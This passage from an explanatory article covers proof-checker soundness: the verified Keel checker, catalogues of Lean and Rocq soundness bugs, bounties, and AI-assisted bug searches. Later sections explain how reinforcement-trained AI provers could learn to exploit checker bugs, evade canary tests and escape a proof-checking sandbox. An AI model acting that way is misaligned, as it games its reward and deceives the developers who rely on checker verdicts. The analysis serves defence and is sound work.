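Another bug came from a rule for comparing products. It replaced the comparison y × a < x × a with a condition that, for y different from x and a different from 0, amounts to "y < x exactly when a is positive". This is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But a computer that stores numbers in 8 bits can only represent −128 to 127, and larger results wrap around. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, then y × a becomes −128, which is less than 0, so the comparison is true. The replacement is false, because a is positive but 64 is not less than 0. Cai and colleagues used this mistake to build a 13-step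 proof that "refuted" every formula, even those that are always true. Linux with BCF's checker accepted forged proofs, so an unsafe program could pass a safety check.

Keel replaces this checker, and Cai and colleagues used Lean to prove three main properties of it:

- If Keel accepts a proof, the formula really is contradictory, which means that no values of its variables make it true.
- The C code never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array, and it frees all the memory it uses.
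- The time and memory it needs grow at most in proportion to the size of its input.

The first proof establishes the logical soundness of a version of the checker written as a simple Lean program. It goes through the 50 rules and shows that each conclusion follows from the original formula, so if the last conclusion is False, the formula must be contradictory. One of the rules applies entries from a table of 164 algebraic identities, each with its own proof. The faulty product rule was found when its proof failed.

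The authors then rewrote the checker in EmbC, a small part of the C language that they defined inside Lean, and proved that this version accepts a proof only if the simple one does. The theorem holds however Linux handles the checker's memory requests, including when they fail. To bound time and memory, Keel starts with two budgets proportional to the size of its input. It deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the proof if either runs out. An attacker therefore can't stall the machine with a small proof that takes hours to check. None of the 1,891 test proofs ran out of budget, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall.

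Gödel's theorem causes no difficulty here because Keel's logic is so weak. Its formulas are about true-or-false values and numbers with a fixed number of bits, so every variable has finitely many possible values, and Lean can define exactly what each formula means. This weakness is also Keel's main limitation. A prover whose output Keel checks could prove that a piece of code stays within its memory, but Keel's formulas can't express Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem is about all whole numbers.

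The verification stops at C source code. Cai and colleagues list what they trust: the part of Linux that writes the formula, their definitions of fixed-size arithmetic and of EmbC, their description of how Linux responds to requests, a 268-line program that prints EmbC as ordinary C, and the C compiler. The list omits Lean, which checked all the proofs. They reduced the risk of error in their definition of EmbC by proving that it agrees with Clight, an established formal definition of a large part of C.

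The theorems about the checker depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The comparison with Clight uses two more, for external functions and for embedded machine instructions. The list of axioms matters because a Lean proof can use any axiom its author adds, and an unfinished proof also shows up as an extra axiom.

Cai and colleagues used two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to help write the proofs, but chose the design and the theorems themselves. They say they do not rely on the AI tools for the proofs' correctness, since Lean checks every proof. This is a good defence of the proofs, which are long. The one connecting the EmbC version to the simple checker has 52,398 lines. But the AI tools also helped develop EmbC and the program that prints it as C, and both are on the list of things to trust. No theorem covers the printing program, so someone has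 to read its 268 lines.

So far, Keel has run only in tests, on a version of Linux modified to use BCF. Its creators hope that the Linux developers will adopt it.

### Who checks the checker's proof?

If the proof that Keel is correct relies on Lean, we also need a reason to trust Lean. Keel's C code has about 6,600 lines, nearly the same number as Lean's kernel, so verifying Keel may seem only to replace one program that people must trust with another.

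Relying on Lean to verify Keel is safer than trusting an unverified Keel, because the two programs face different inputs. Attackers can send Keel as many proofs as they like, and an unverified checker fails if even one of them exploits a bug. Lean only has to check one fixed collection of proofs correctly, the ones about Keel. Bugs that these proofs don't exploit have no effect on Keel, and if someone finds a new bug in Lean, anyone can recheck the same proofs with the repaired version. The benefit grows when people use one proof assistant to verify many programs, because making its kernel more reliable then helps all of them.

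Harrison faced a harder version of the problem, since he used HOL Light to check a proof about HOL Light. A bug in the kernel could have let him "prove" that the kernel had no bugs. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had met in any other work affected this one proof. He also noted that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle, which implements a similar logic with very different code and is unlikely to have the same bug.

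The answer about coincidence assumes an honest author. Anyone who knows how to prove False in Lean can also "prove" that a deliberately flawed checker is correct, and the bug of July 2026 shows that proofs of False have been possible. There is no sign that this happened with Keel, and some of the evidence for Keel doesn't depend on Lean. Keel rejected the forged proofs that BCF's checker had accepted, and it ran on 64 million randomly altered proofs without crashing or leaking memory. Still, people who distrust an AI prover should not let it write the correctness proof for its own checker and then check that proof in only one system. Harrison's answer about exporting the proof still works against a dishonest author, because a proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will probably fail in a kernel with different code.

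A failed attempt to verify a checker can also be useful. After the proof about the product rule failed, anyone could confirm the mistake with the numbers 64, 0 and 2, without trusting Lean. A successful proof of consistency is harder to interpret, because an inconsistent system could also produce one.

The value of a further proof depends on which of the three claims it supports. A consistency proof has to assume more than the logic can prove, as Harrison did with his larger set and Carneiro with inaccessible cardinals. A proof in a stronger system should do little to reassure someone who doubts HOL, because it mostly asks them to trust the stronger system instead. Consistency proofs are mainly useful for connecting an unfamiliar logic to set theory.

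A proof can add real confidence that a program follows its rules. Instead of having to find every mistake in thousands of lines of code, a reviewer can read the theorem and its definitions and recheck the proof in more than one system. The definitions remain a weak point because a second proof assistant will accept the same wrong definition as the first.

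## Soundness bugs found so far

Most people who use a proof assistant rely on a kernel that nobody has proved correct. Their main evidence that it accepts only what the logic allows is its past performance, so public records of soundness bugs matter a good deal. Some developers have kept these records much more carefully than others.

### Isabelle and the HOL family

Paulson, who created Isabelle, estimated in January 2026 that it had about one error every ten years, citing one from 2015 and one from 2025. But in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Machine Logic, about a bug in Lean, he wrote that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too and that, for all he knew, someone would discover a monstrous new one the next day.

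In October 2007, Hasan Amjad asked on the HOL developers' mailing list how many soundness bugs people had found in released versions over the past decade, because he wanted to praise the LCF design in a grant proposal. Slind recalled one that a colleague had found by reading the kernel's source closely while modifying it. The last one he remembered before that was from 1990 or 1991. Homeier (2007) then added one from about 1994 that Slind had missed. Homeier's friend Ray Toal had found that the rule for replacing type variables mishandled those that appeared in a theorem's assumptions, which made it possible to prove "1 = 2" or something similar. From memory, the two had listed three bugs in about 17 years.

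Toal's bug was in the same rule as Harrison's example of a renaming bug, the most common kind in this family. Harrison also mentions at least one occasion when someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but the result came from a bug in the prover. So a soundness bug had spoiled a piece of work by accident at least once, although Paulson had never seen it happen.

### Rocq

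Rocq, formerly Coq, has the fullest record of soundness bugs. For each critical bug since version 8.0, released in 2004, its *critical-bugs.md* file gives the faulty component, the affected versions, the finder and usually an estimate of the risk. The copy released with version 8.20 in 2024 lists 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. That is nearly three a year over twenty years, though people who write about Rocq have often put the rate at about one a year. The list is broad, however, and includes a fault that never reached a release and some standard library axioms that contradicted other parts of the system.

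Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in the *conversion machines*, three programs in the kernel that decide by calculation whether two expressions are equal. Two of the machines compile the expressions first to save time. One of these two treated some different constructors (the basic ways to make a member of a type) as the same when a type had more than 256 constructors. The kernel could then accept a proof that two different constructors are equal. The logic also proves that they are unequal, and the two results together prove False.

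A single feature can cause soundness bugs for years. In May 2006 the developers added template polymorphism, which lets one inductive type work at several universe levels. They fixed soundness bugs in it in 2011, January 2014, August 2019 and November 2019.

When the developers rate a bug's risk, they mostly mean the risk that someone will hit it by accident. They describe several bugs as unlikely to occur by chance, and rate the risk of one as "none" because an attacker would have to craft a compiled proof file by hand. These ratings are sensible for a community of honest users, but they don't cover the risk of accepting compiled files from an untrusted prover, which could craft such a file.

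The 2024 list doesn't include the bugs found in 2026, seven of which came from an AI-assisted search. Several now have entries in public catalogues of security flaws. *CVE-2026-72714 Detail*, published by the US National Vulnerability Database on 24 August, describes a bug in how Rocq restores its check on universe levels after a user switches it off inside a module. When the module closed, Rocq reported the check as on again, but the kernel left it off and would accept a version of the "type of all types" paradox. Rocq's report on the axioms behind a proof also showed nothing wrong. No fix existed at that date. Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, reported the bug to Fedora, a Linux distribution, which closed the report on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

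Two other entries concern the check that recursive functions terminate. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, the kernel examined a function's calls to itself but overlooked some calls between functions defined together. Version 9.2.0 fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes the kernel continuing to use information about a type after a proof step had changed that type. As of August, the developers had proposed a fix but not adopted it.

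### Lean

In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that Lean 4's soundness bugs had been in extension layers, not in the core type-checking logic. Eight more soundness bugs became known between July and September. The table gives the first release that fixed each one. Its last column concerns *comparator*, a tool that checks a proof separately from the code that produced it. The developers recommend it for proofs that may be dishonest.

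| Release | Fault | Repair | Comparator affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Some definitions could contain variables that nothing had introduced (#14498) | Kernel rejects them | No |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Some arguments of nested inductive types escaped type checking (#14577) | Kernel checks them | Yes |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Kernel missed some universe levels that can turn out to be the level of statements (#14613) | Kernel recognises them | Yes |
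| 4.33.0 | A user's names could clash with names the kernel makes up for nested types (#14616) | Kernel rejects such names | No |
| 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system (#14609) | Corrected | No |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | Kernel combined remembered equalities that it should have kept apart (#14806) | Kernel remembers each pair separately | Not stated |
| 4.34.0 | Kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not tell whether a term was a statement (#14807) | Kernel rejects such terms | Not stated |
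| 4.34.0 | A counter used to manage memory could overflow (#14838) | Lean never frees an object whose counter overflows | Not stated |

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Exploiting it requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the developers did not count the bug as a new line of attack.

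The bug in nested types was more serious, because running the kernel separately from the prover's code did not prevent it. Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 credit Ramana Kumar with finding it, who had published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that relied on the bug. De Moura's postmortem, as quoted on Tildes, calls it an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. The developers had a fix ready one hour after they received a short proof of False.

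They then reviewed the kernel more broadly. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes list twelve changes to it. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one fixes a possible soundness bug. The other six are precautions or have no known effect on soundness. Even so, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, which are described in the Lean 4.34.0 release notes. All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they threaten people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not people who only check their own work.

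De Moura's description from March fits the bug in nested types, one of the features Carneiro had singled out as a real addition to the theory. It is a weaker fit for the bugs Selsam found, because they involve deciding whether two expressions are equal and whether something is a statement, which are both close to the centre of what Lean's type checker does.

### Sorting the bugs by cause

Harrison divided HOL's bugs into errors in the logic and errors in the code, and noted that the two are hard to tell apart when nobody has specified the logic rigorously. When the prover is untrusted, it helps to divide the errors in the code further, because different kinds need different defences.

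When the flaw is in the logic, the code correctly follows unsound rules. Early HOL had such a flaw in its rule for defining constants. In Rocq, a library of sets assumed that any two statements that imply each other are equal, which turned out to contradict the rule for accepting recursive functions. The library had been inconsistent from the beginning without anyone knowing. The developers tightened the recursion rule in October 2014. Neither a proof that the code followed the old rules nor a second checker using the same rules would have helped.

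In most of the bugs in the table, the rule is right but the code lacks a check needed to enforce it in some unusual case. The skipped safeguard (#14807) is one example. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. The statement "there is a whole number" can be proved by giving 0 or by giving 1, and Lean treats those two proofs as equal. If a user could extract the number from a proof, 0 would therefore equal 1. To prevent this, Lean's kernel blocks extracting data from proofs, so it has to check whether a given term is a proof. When that check got stuck, the kernel treated the term as if it were not a proof. It now stops with an error.

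Developers also introduce bugs when they take shortcuts for speed, especially in specialised arithmetic code. Rocq 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 did some long multiplications wrongly on 32-bit computers, a bug the developers rated critical. Lean can use an outside library, GMP, for large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain errors that can make Lean unsound in rare cases, so Lean 4.34.0 cannot be built with them.

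The remembered equalities (#14806) were a different kind of shortcut. Lean's kernel saved time by grouping together expressions it had found equal. Once it had matched x with y and y with z, it would accept that x equals z, even where its own test could not confirm this. The result of a check therefore depended on which checks had come before, and a crafted proof could exploit the order. A slower kernel that stored no earlier results would not have had this bug.

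Finally, a bad proof may get past a kernel whose rules and checks are correct. Lean can run compiled code and accept the answer without repeating the calculation in the kernel. It is supposed to list this as an extra axiom, but Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, derived a contradiction without the axiom appearing in the list. He proposed turning the underlying function into an axiom so that it would always appear. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a similar bug, which the security company came across while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A fault in the function that extracts substrings led Lean 4.33.1 to show check marks beside a meaningless proof. Trail of Bits stressed that the kernel was not at fault.

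The overflowing counter (#14838) belongs here too. Lean's runtime, the code that supports its programs as they run, counts how many places use each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. If the count overflows, the runtime can free an object that the kernel is still using. An attacker could use this to prove False on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Rocq had a worse bug in the code that reads compiled proof files. Until version 8.19, a crafted file could make its separate checker, coqchk, run code of the attacker's choice, which would let a prover bypass the proof check.

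The argument for making a checker the sandbox's only exit assumes that the logic is consistent, that the checker is correct, and that the prover has not interfered with the checking. A flaw in the logic breaks the first assumption, and missing checks and shortcuts break the second. A route round the kernel usually breaks the third, and the defence against it is to control how the proof reaches the checker.

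### What a clean record can show

Suppose a checker has processed n proofs and has never accepted a bad one. If each proof independently has the same probability p of exploiting a bug, then the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p that makes this less than 5% is hard to reconcile with the record. The largest value that remains plausible therefore satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean proofs, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. For the roughly 40,000 theorems in Metamath's library, the bound would be about one in 13,000.

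Even for honest users, this is too optimistic. Theorems in one library are not independent, because the same people write them in the same style with the same few features, so 40,000 of them may test a checker no better than a much smaller, more varied collection. Someone also has to establish that the run was clean, which is hard because a proof that exploits a bug by accident looks like any other accepted proof. Enrico Tassi found one of Rocq's bugs only when he ran coqchk over a large library of existing mathematics.

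The bound fails completely for a hostile prover, because p measures how often honest proofs hit a bug. For the bug in Lean's nested types, for example, p was zero among ordinary users. The part of Lean that processes users' source text checks the arguments that the kernel ignored, so only a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel could reach the bug. Even a billion clean proofs from ordinary users would have given no information about what would happen when someone searched for a bug.

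A prover with its own copy of the checker can also search for bugs privately before submitting anything. Suppose a random candidate has a probability p of one in a billion of exploiting a bug. An honest user who submits 1,000 proofs has about one chance in a million of hitting it. But a prover that tries N candidates has a 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ chance of at least one success, which reaches 95% when N is about 3/p, or three billion tries. It can then submit only the candidate that worked, so people see a single submission, which the checker wrongly accepts. A capable prover would search the checker's source code for a missing check, as Hulin and Selsam did with the help of AI models, rather than try candidates at random.

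The risk from such a prover depends on whether a bug exists that it can find with the effort available to it. Determined searches that found nothing would be evidence against such a bug, but Lean had no such record in the summer of 2026, when its developers fixed eight soundness bugs in less than eight weeks. It seems more likely that the searchers improved than that the kernel suddenly got worse. According to Tildes, Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the nested-types bug had just become available. Each fix leaves one fewer bug to exploit, but steady discoveries also suggest that more remain. If equally strong searches continued but found no more bugs, there would be good reason to trust the kernel more, at least against provers no stronger than the searchers.

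### Why the counts are hard to compare

The number of known bugs in a system depends on how many it had and what share of them people found, so these totals are not enough to rank Isabelle ahead of Rocq. If one system started with 100 bugs and another with 12, and reviewers found ten in each, the totals would be the same, but the first system would have 90 bugs left and the second would have two.

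The share of bugs that people find depends heavily on who is looking. Gaëtan Gilbert, one of Rocq's developers, found or helped to find 13 of the 55 bugs on its list. Without his work, Rocq's record would look much better, but Rocq would be less safe. Having more users also makes it more likely that someone will find a bug, although the Lean bugs of 2026 suggest that a few determined people with strong AI models can outdo thousands of ordinary users.

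The number of soundness bugs also depends on a checker's features. HOL Light has no compiled conversion machines, so it could not have had most of the 19 bugs found in Rocq's. This is an advantage when vetting an untrusted prover, but it comes from the kernel doing less and is little evidence of how carefully the kernel was written.

People also disagree about what to count. Rocq's list includes bugs that only a specially written plugin can exploit. Nobody seems to count the five lines of code that let Adams prove False in HOL Light, because they rely on known weaknesses of OCaml. The same bug can also be counted twice. Two of the fixes in Lean 4.33.0 had already appeared in the July releases. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* covers a bug that Rocq's developers had already listed as unfixed. Adding the security advisories to the developers'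 list therefore overstates the total.

Severity scores can understate soundness bugs. VulnCheck gave the Rocq bug with the stuck setting 6.8 out of 10, or "medium". That may be fair for software used mostly by honest people, but when the checker is the only safeguard, a bug that lets someone prove False is a complete failure.

A better use of these records is to work out which known bugs a submitted proof could have reached in a particular setup. Comparator would have stopped three of the five soundness bugs that Lean 4.33.0 lists. Rocq's coqchk leaves out the two compiled conversion machines, and the developers record it as unaffected by 16 of the 19 conversion bugs. Such figures are more useful than the totals for choosing an AI prover's checker, because they show which parts of a system are safer to leave out.

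## Bounties, wagers and AI-assisted searches for soundness bugs

A *soundness bounty* is an offer to pay anyone who finds a soundness bug in a checker, which can get more people to look for one. A valid claim shows that the checker had a bug. If nobody claims the money, the checker may be sound, or people may have thought the prize was too small.

### Prizes for breaking a checker

Mark Adams, who warned in 2012 that paid contractors might exploit soundness bugs, offers $100 for any soundness-related problem in his own proof assistant, HOL Zero. The offer appears in the system's README, *HOL Zero*, which refers readers to a separate file about the bounty. The system is a small target, since Adams wrote it mainly to recheck proofs from other systems and its built-in theory covers only functions, logic, pairs and natural numbers. He thanks 17 people for comments and suggestions, including Harrison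 and other developers of proof assistants, so some of the people best able to find a bug have at least taken an interest. The README lists no winners or bugs, so it does not show whether he has ever had to pay.

"Soundness-related" may cover more than proofs of False. Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) gives an example from HOL Light in which every theorem is true but one is displayed misleadingly. HOL Light lets a user name a variable "!y. y", even though "!" is its symbol for "for every". The true theorem that some number x equals this variable is then displayed as "there is an x such that every y equals x", which is false.

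Some challenges offer no money. The goal of *Break the System*, a task on a proving-contest website, is to prove False in Isabelle, Coq or Lean 3. In ACL2, the goal is to prove the false claim that the first item of every list is empty.

It is unclear whether anyone offers a standing cash bounty on Lean, Rocq, Metamath or Candle in 2026. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security advisory about the bug in nested types, mentions none. It also notes that the Lean project had no security policy file and had not enabled GitHub's private vulnerability reporting. Someone who found a Lean bug in August 2026 therefore had less guidance on reporting it than many ordinary software projects provide.

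### Prizes for theorems

Other people have offered prizes for machine-checked proofs of particular theorems. Geoffrey Irving pointed out on the Lean forum in 2024 that these prizes are also soundness bounties, because anyone who can prove False can claim all of them.

The Flyspeck project, which finished in 2014, paid bounties for proofs. The mathematician Tom Hales started it to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. According to Adams, Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and put a cash bounty on each. He reran every submission in HOL Light and accepted it if it added no axioms and stored the agreed statement under an agreed name. About ten people earned money this way.

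Because of such payments, Adams thought that an auditor should assume malice and ignore arguments that an accident is unlikely. To show how hard a trick can be to spot, he included in his article a fragment of Flyspeck code that he had altered so that HOL Light accepted a false lemma, and challenged readers to work out how. His warning was about incentives and did not depend on any real contributor having cheated.

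A contributor to a smaller scheme did cheat openly. Hirai (2017), in *Blockchains*, describes Proof Market, a website he ran where people could offer bitcoins for proofs in Coq. He offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of False. In January 2014 someone claimed it with a submission that defined a new type, also called False, with one member, and then gave that member as the proof. Coq's kernel was correct to accept this, since the new False was provable. Hirai had already banned several risky commands from submissions, but the website did not check that "False" still meant what he intended.

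The winner later wrote to Hirai that he still hoped to prove Coq itself inconsistent. Hirai remarks that anything was indeed provable in Coq, and he closed the site. Adams lists four soundness flaws found in Coq 8.4, the version the site used. In *Is there a bounty system?*, a Lean forum thread started by Khoriaty (2024), Kevin Buzzard recalled that each new proof of False had emptied the market of bounties until the organisers seemed to give up.

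Fomin (2024), in *blockchain theorem bounties*, announced a program that held money on a blockchain and paid it to whoever submitted a correct Lean proof. The first version pasted the statement and the proof into one file, ran Lean, and looked for errors and for "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished proof. Within an hour of the announcement, Kim Morrison suggested posting a bounty for a proof of False, so that people would start to find the holes in the checker. Fomin did so the same morning, using play money.

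Carneiro warned Fomin that putting money on a theorem makes people think first about how to cheat, and that the prizes would be "cleaned out several times". He said that Lean was not designed for security, and recommended a simple checker such as Metamath, HOL Light or Metamath Zero if Fomin wanted one that could withstand this. (*Proofgold* describes a blockchain that offers bounties and has a checker for a form of higher-order logic at its core.) Niels Voss thought that occasional thefts might be acceptable if the sums stayed small, because each would reveal an exploit. Morrison worried about publicity, because people who heard that a checker based on Lean had accepted False would conclude that Lean itself had.

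Fomin soon switched to SafeVerify, a more careful program by the forum member GasStationManager. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that SafeVerify accepted. Hanson had used an unsafe Lean function to disguise −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, even though natural numbers can't be negative. The kernel's fast arithmetic mishandled this value and gave the result that it was neither at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than it. Every natural number must be one or the other, so this is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from it.

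Hanson, a volunteer, found the flaw in SafeVerify and disclosed it for free, more than a year after Fomin first invited people to prove False. He noted that he could in principle have used the trick to claim Fomin's bounties, which were still in play money. GasStationManager fixed SafeVerify in less than six hours.

Neither Hirai's winner nor Hanson needed a mistake in the rules of the logic. One changed what the statement meant, and the other got a malformed object past the program meant to reject it. Theorem prizes mostly test the whole system around a kernel. This is useful for anyone who plans to check an AI prover's output, because the prover can also attack the weakest part of the system. But such a prize can end long before anyone has seriously tested the kernel.

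### What an unclaimed bounty is worth

Suppose someone initially gives a probability p to the checker having an exploitable bug. If there is one, let s be the probability that somebody finds it while the bounty is open, and d the probability that the finder claims the prize. A checker with a bug then has an unclaimed bounty with probability 1 − sd, and a checker without one always does. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a bug after the bounty has gone unclaimed is

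p(1 − sd) / (1 − p × sd).

An unclaimed bounty is strong evidence against a bug only if people searched thoroughly and would have claimed the bounty if they had found one. Suppose the probability of a bug is initially p = 50%. If hardly anyone looks, so that an existing bug would lead to a claim only 1% of the time (sd = 1%), the lack of a claim lowers that probability only to 49.7%. If a thorough search would lead to a claim 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 9%.

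The size of the prize affects both s and d. A hundred dollars pays for perhaps an hour or two of an expert's time, and finding a kernel bug may take weeks, so anyone who tries for the HOL Zero bounty is probably doing it out of curiosity or for the reputation. The prize also competes with whatever else the finder could do with the bug. The Block's *Coinbase rewards researcher $250,000 for discovering "market-nuking" bug* (2022) describes a flaw that let a customer of the Coinbase exchange try to sell bitcoin while naming an account that held a different cryptocurrency as the source. Coinbase paid 2,500 times the HOL Zero bounty for it, and Wormhole, another cryptocurrency service, offered $10 million after thieves robbed it. If a proof checker guarded that much money, a finder could make far more by exploiting a bug than by claiming $100.

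Soundness bugs can also be found without a financial incentive. Ramana Kumar first revealed the nested-types bug through his false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Kiran Gopinathan reported it three days later.

In 2017 Hirai put 1,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a digital wallet whose code he had proved correct in Isabelle, and invited people to take it. This made the prize match the value of the bug. An attacker who found a flaw would collect by using it, and so would have no reason to save it for later. The challenge tested his code and his description of what the code should do more than Isabelle, but someone could use a proof checker to protect a similar sum.

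No prize would persuade a hostile AI prover to reveal a bug it could use to escape its sandbox, so d is close to zero for such a prover. A bounty can help only by getting people, and AI systems working for them, to find the bug first.

### Searches with AI models

A deliberate search can be more informative than an open bounty because its organisers can report how hard they tried. In March 2026 the researcher Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, look for soundness bugs in several checkers, with hints from experts and about 72 hours of compute. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda (a separately written checker for Lean), one in Lean4Lean (Carneiro's partly verified checker), and none in Lean's official kernel.

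The model produced seven proofs that exposed bugs in Rocq and none that did so in Lean, but this does not show that Lean is sounder. Stérin cautioned that the hints for Rocq were more precise, and a precise hint can save most of the work of finding a bug. Lean may still have soundness bugs that this model did not find with the hints and time it had.

The March search found no bug in Lean, but it missed the nested-types bug, which according to Brossard affected every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0. By September, Hulin and Selsam had found four more bugs with the help of OpenAI's models. Someone who thought in March that Lean had a 50% chance of containing a bug, and that the search had a 90% chance of finding one if it existed, would have lowered the 50% to 9% after the search, even though Lean did contain a bug.

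Researchers could estimate s by putting known bugs back into an old copy of a kernel, running the same search on it, and counting how many the model finds. Even a rough estimate would be more informative than knowing only that a search found nothing. Researchers would have to choose bugs that the model had not read about in its training data, and artificial bugs might be easier to find than natural ones.

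A search that finds no soundness bugs also becomes weaker evidence of soundness as models improve, so anyone relying on such a search should repeat it with each stronger model. Leonardo de Moura said of the nested-types bug that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are so good at exploiting soundness bugs.

### When training rewards a soundness bug

An AI prover may learn to break its checker without anyone asking it to. Developers train many provers by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make the rewarded attempts more likely. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, observed that recent provers, including DeepSeek Prover V2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, seemed to get their reward directly from a proof checker. If the checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will eventually find it, and training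 will then reinforce its use.

A model in training has a strong incentive to exploit soundness bugs. Suppose it can honestly prove 60 of every 100 training problems. Once it can prove False, it can "prove" all 100, including any that are false. The developers see the success rate go up, as they hoped, and have no sign that the checker has failed.

This had already happened on a small scale, with a flaw outside the kernel. DeepSeek Prover V2's published solutions to a set of competition problems included a proof that relied on "apply?", a command that asks Lean to suggest a next step and should not complete a proof. Jason Rute, another member of the forum, explained that the developers had relied too heavily on the part of Lean that processes source text. That part could drop a theorem, so the absence of kernel errors does not show that the theorem was checked. He added that the model may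 have "thought" it was taking a legitimate step, so a prover can exploit a checker without being hostile.

GasStationManager suggested mixing some false statements into the training problems as *canaries*. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the developers know something is wrong. Suppose 1% of the problems are canaries and the model uses its exploit on 300 problems without recognizing the canaries. The chance that none of the 300 is a canary is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But Rute pointed out that a language model may not even try to prove something obviously false. A model that uses its exploit only on plausible statements would avoid most canaries. Developers could instead include both a difficult statement and its negation, since at least one of them must be unprovable in a consistent logic. However, they would notice a problem only if the model "proved" both.

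If developers discard every version of a model that gets caught by a canary and keep training the others, they may select for models that avoid canaries. GasStationManager raised this worry but did not know whether it would happen in practice.

His other idea was to have a second language model read each proof without access to Lean. He tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both noticed that "apply?" did not finish the DeepSeek proof. But both rejected a proof that Lean had accepted, about how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, because they could not follow some of its compressed steps. Newer models would probably do better, although a stronger prover may also be better at misleading them.

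Rute doubted that developers would always be chasing new bugs. He thought that if they relied only on a small, heavily inspected kernel and compared each theorem and its axioms with what they had asked for, little would remain to attack except a true kernel bug. Those measures would have caught the DeepSeek proof. But in the summer of 2026, AI models proved able to find true kernel bugs, which weakened the second half of his argument.

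This suggests that a sandbox should not rely only on the checker that rewarded the prover during training. The prover may have submitted millions of attempts to that checker, and any exploit it learned would work again on the first try.

### The wager of September 2026

In September 2026 two people who work on formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI system would soon fool Lean's experts. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year of the announcement:

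- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that attracts discussion on the Lean forum, for example because it claims to settle a significant question.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it there.
- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because the statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, broadly understood.
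- The proof passes Comparator, Lean's separate proof-checking tool.

The loser pays the winner's chosen charity. The bet runs until September 2027, so Thomas cannot have won yet, and there is no sign that Max has won.

Max expects AI companies to spend heavily on training models on Lean, because a computer can check the results, and he thinks reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He wonders whether OpenAI searched for all the Lean bugs it reported or found some because a model had already exploited them during training. Lean's release notes attribute the discovery of the three bugs fixed in September to adversarial testing with AI, which suggests that at least those came from a deliberate search. Max has also worked in computer security, where he learned not to assume that anything is safe.

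Thomas agrees with much of this. He writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, and he expects more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI systems. But he disagrees about how long a cheat would survive expert scrutiny. Lean lets experts inspect a proof in many ways, and he thinks an exploit that fools the kernel will usually look odd in at least one of them. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz "disproof" back out as ordinary source text, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Experts can also search for the few kinds of command that make such tricks possible. He is less comfortable about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since AI models can write 100 million lines, and he admits he has thought less about misleading statements.

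Max is betting on a more convincing fake than the Collatz file. He has said himself that anyone who reviewed that file, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. The three days between its publication and the diagnosis of the kernel bug therefore support his side less than they seem to at first.

Since the stakes are equal, the bet mainly shows that Max puts the probability above one half and Thomas puts it below. The outcome would be only weak evidence about Lean's kernel. Max could win because of a badly written statement, even if the kernel works perfectly. He can also win only if someone discovers the flaw, so Thomas would win if an AI system fooled everyone for the whole year.

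Thomas's reasons for optimism also apply poorly to a sandboxed prover. He relies on skilled people to examine a suspicious proof after the checker has accepted it, and in the strictest version of the sandbox proposal, nobody reads the proof. The people running the sandbox could still automate some of his tests, such as writing each definition back out as source text, and run them before accepting a proof. But a prover that knew about those tests could search for an exploit that passes them too.

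## Using several independent checkers

A prover that has learned to exploit one checker may be unable to exploit another. People who run a prover can therefore require several *independent checkers*, separately written programs for the same logic, to accept a proof before they rely on it. But these programs can still make the same mistakes, and a prover can look for ways to exploit them all.

### What a second checker is worth

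Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, the probability that both accept a given bad proof is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

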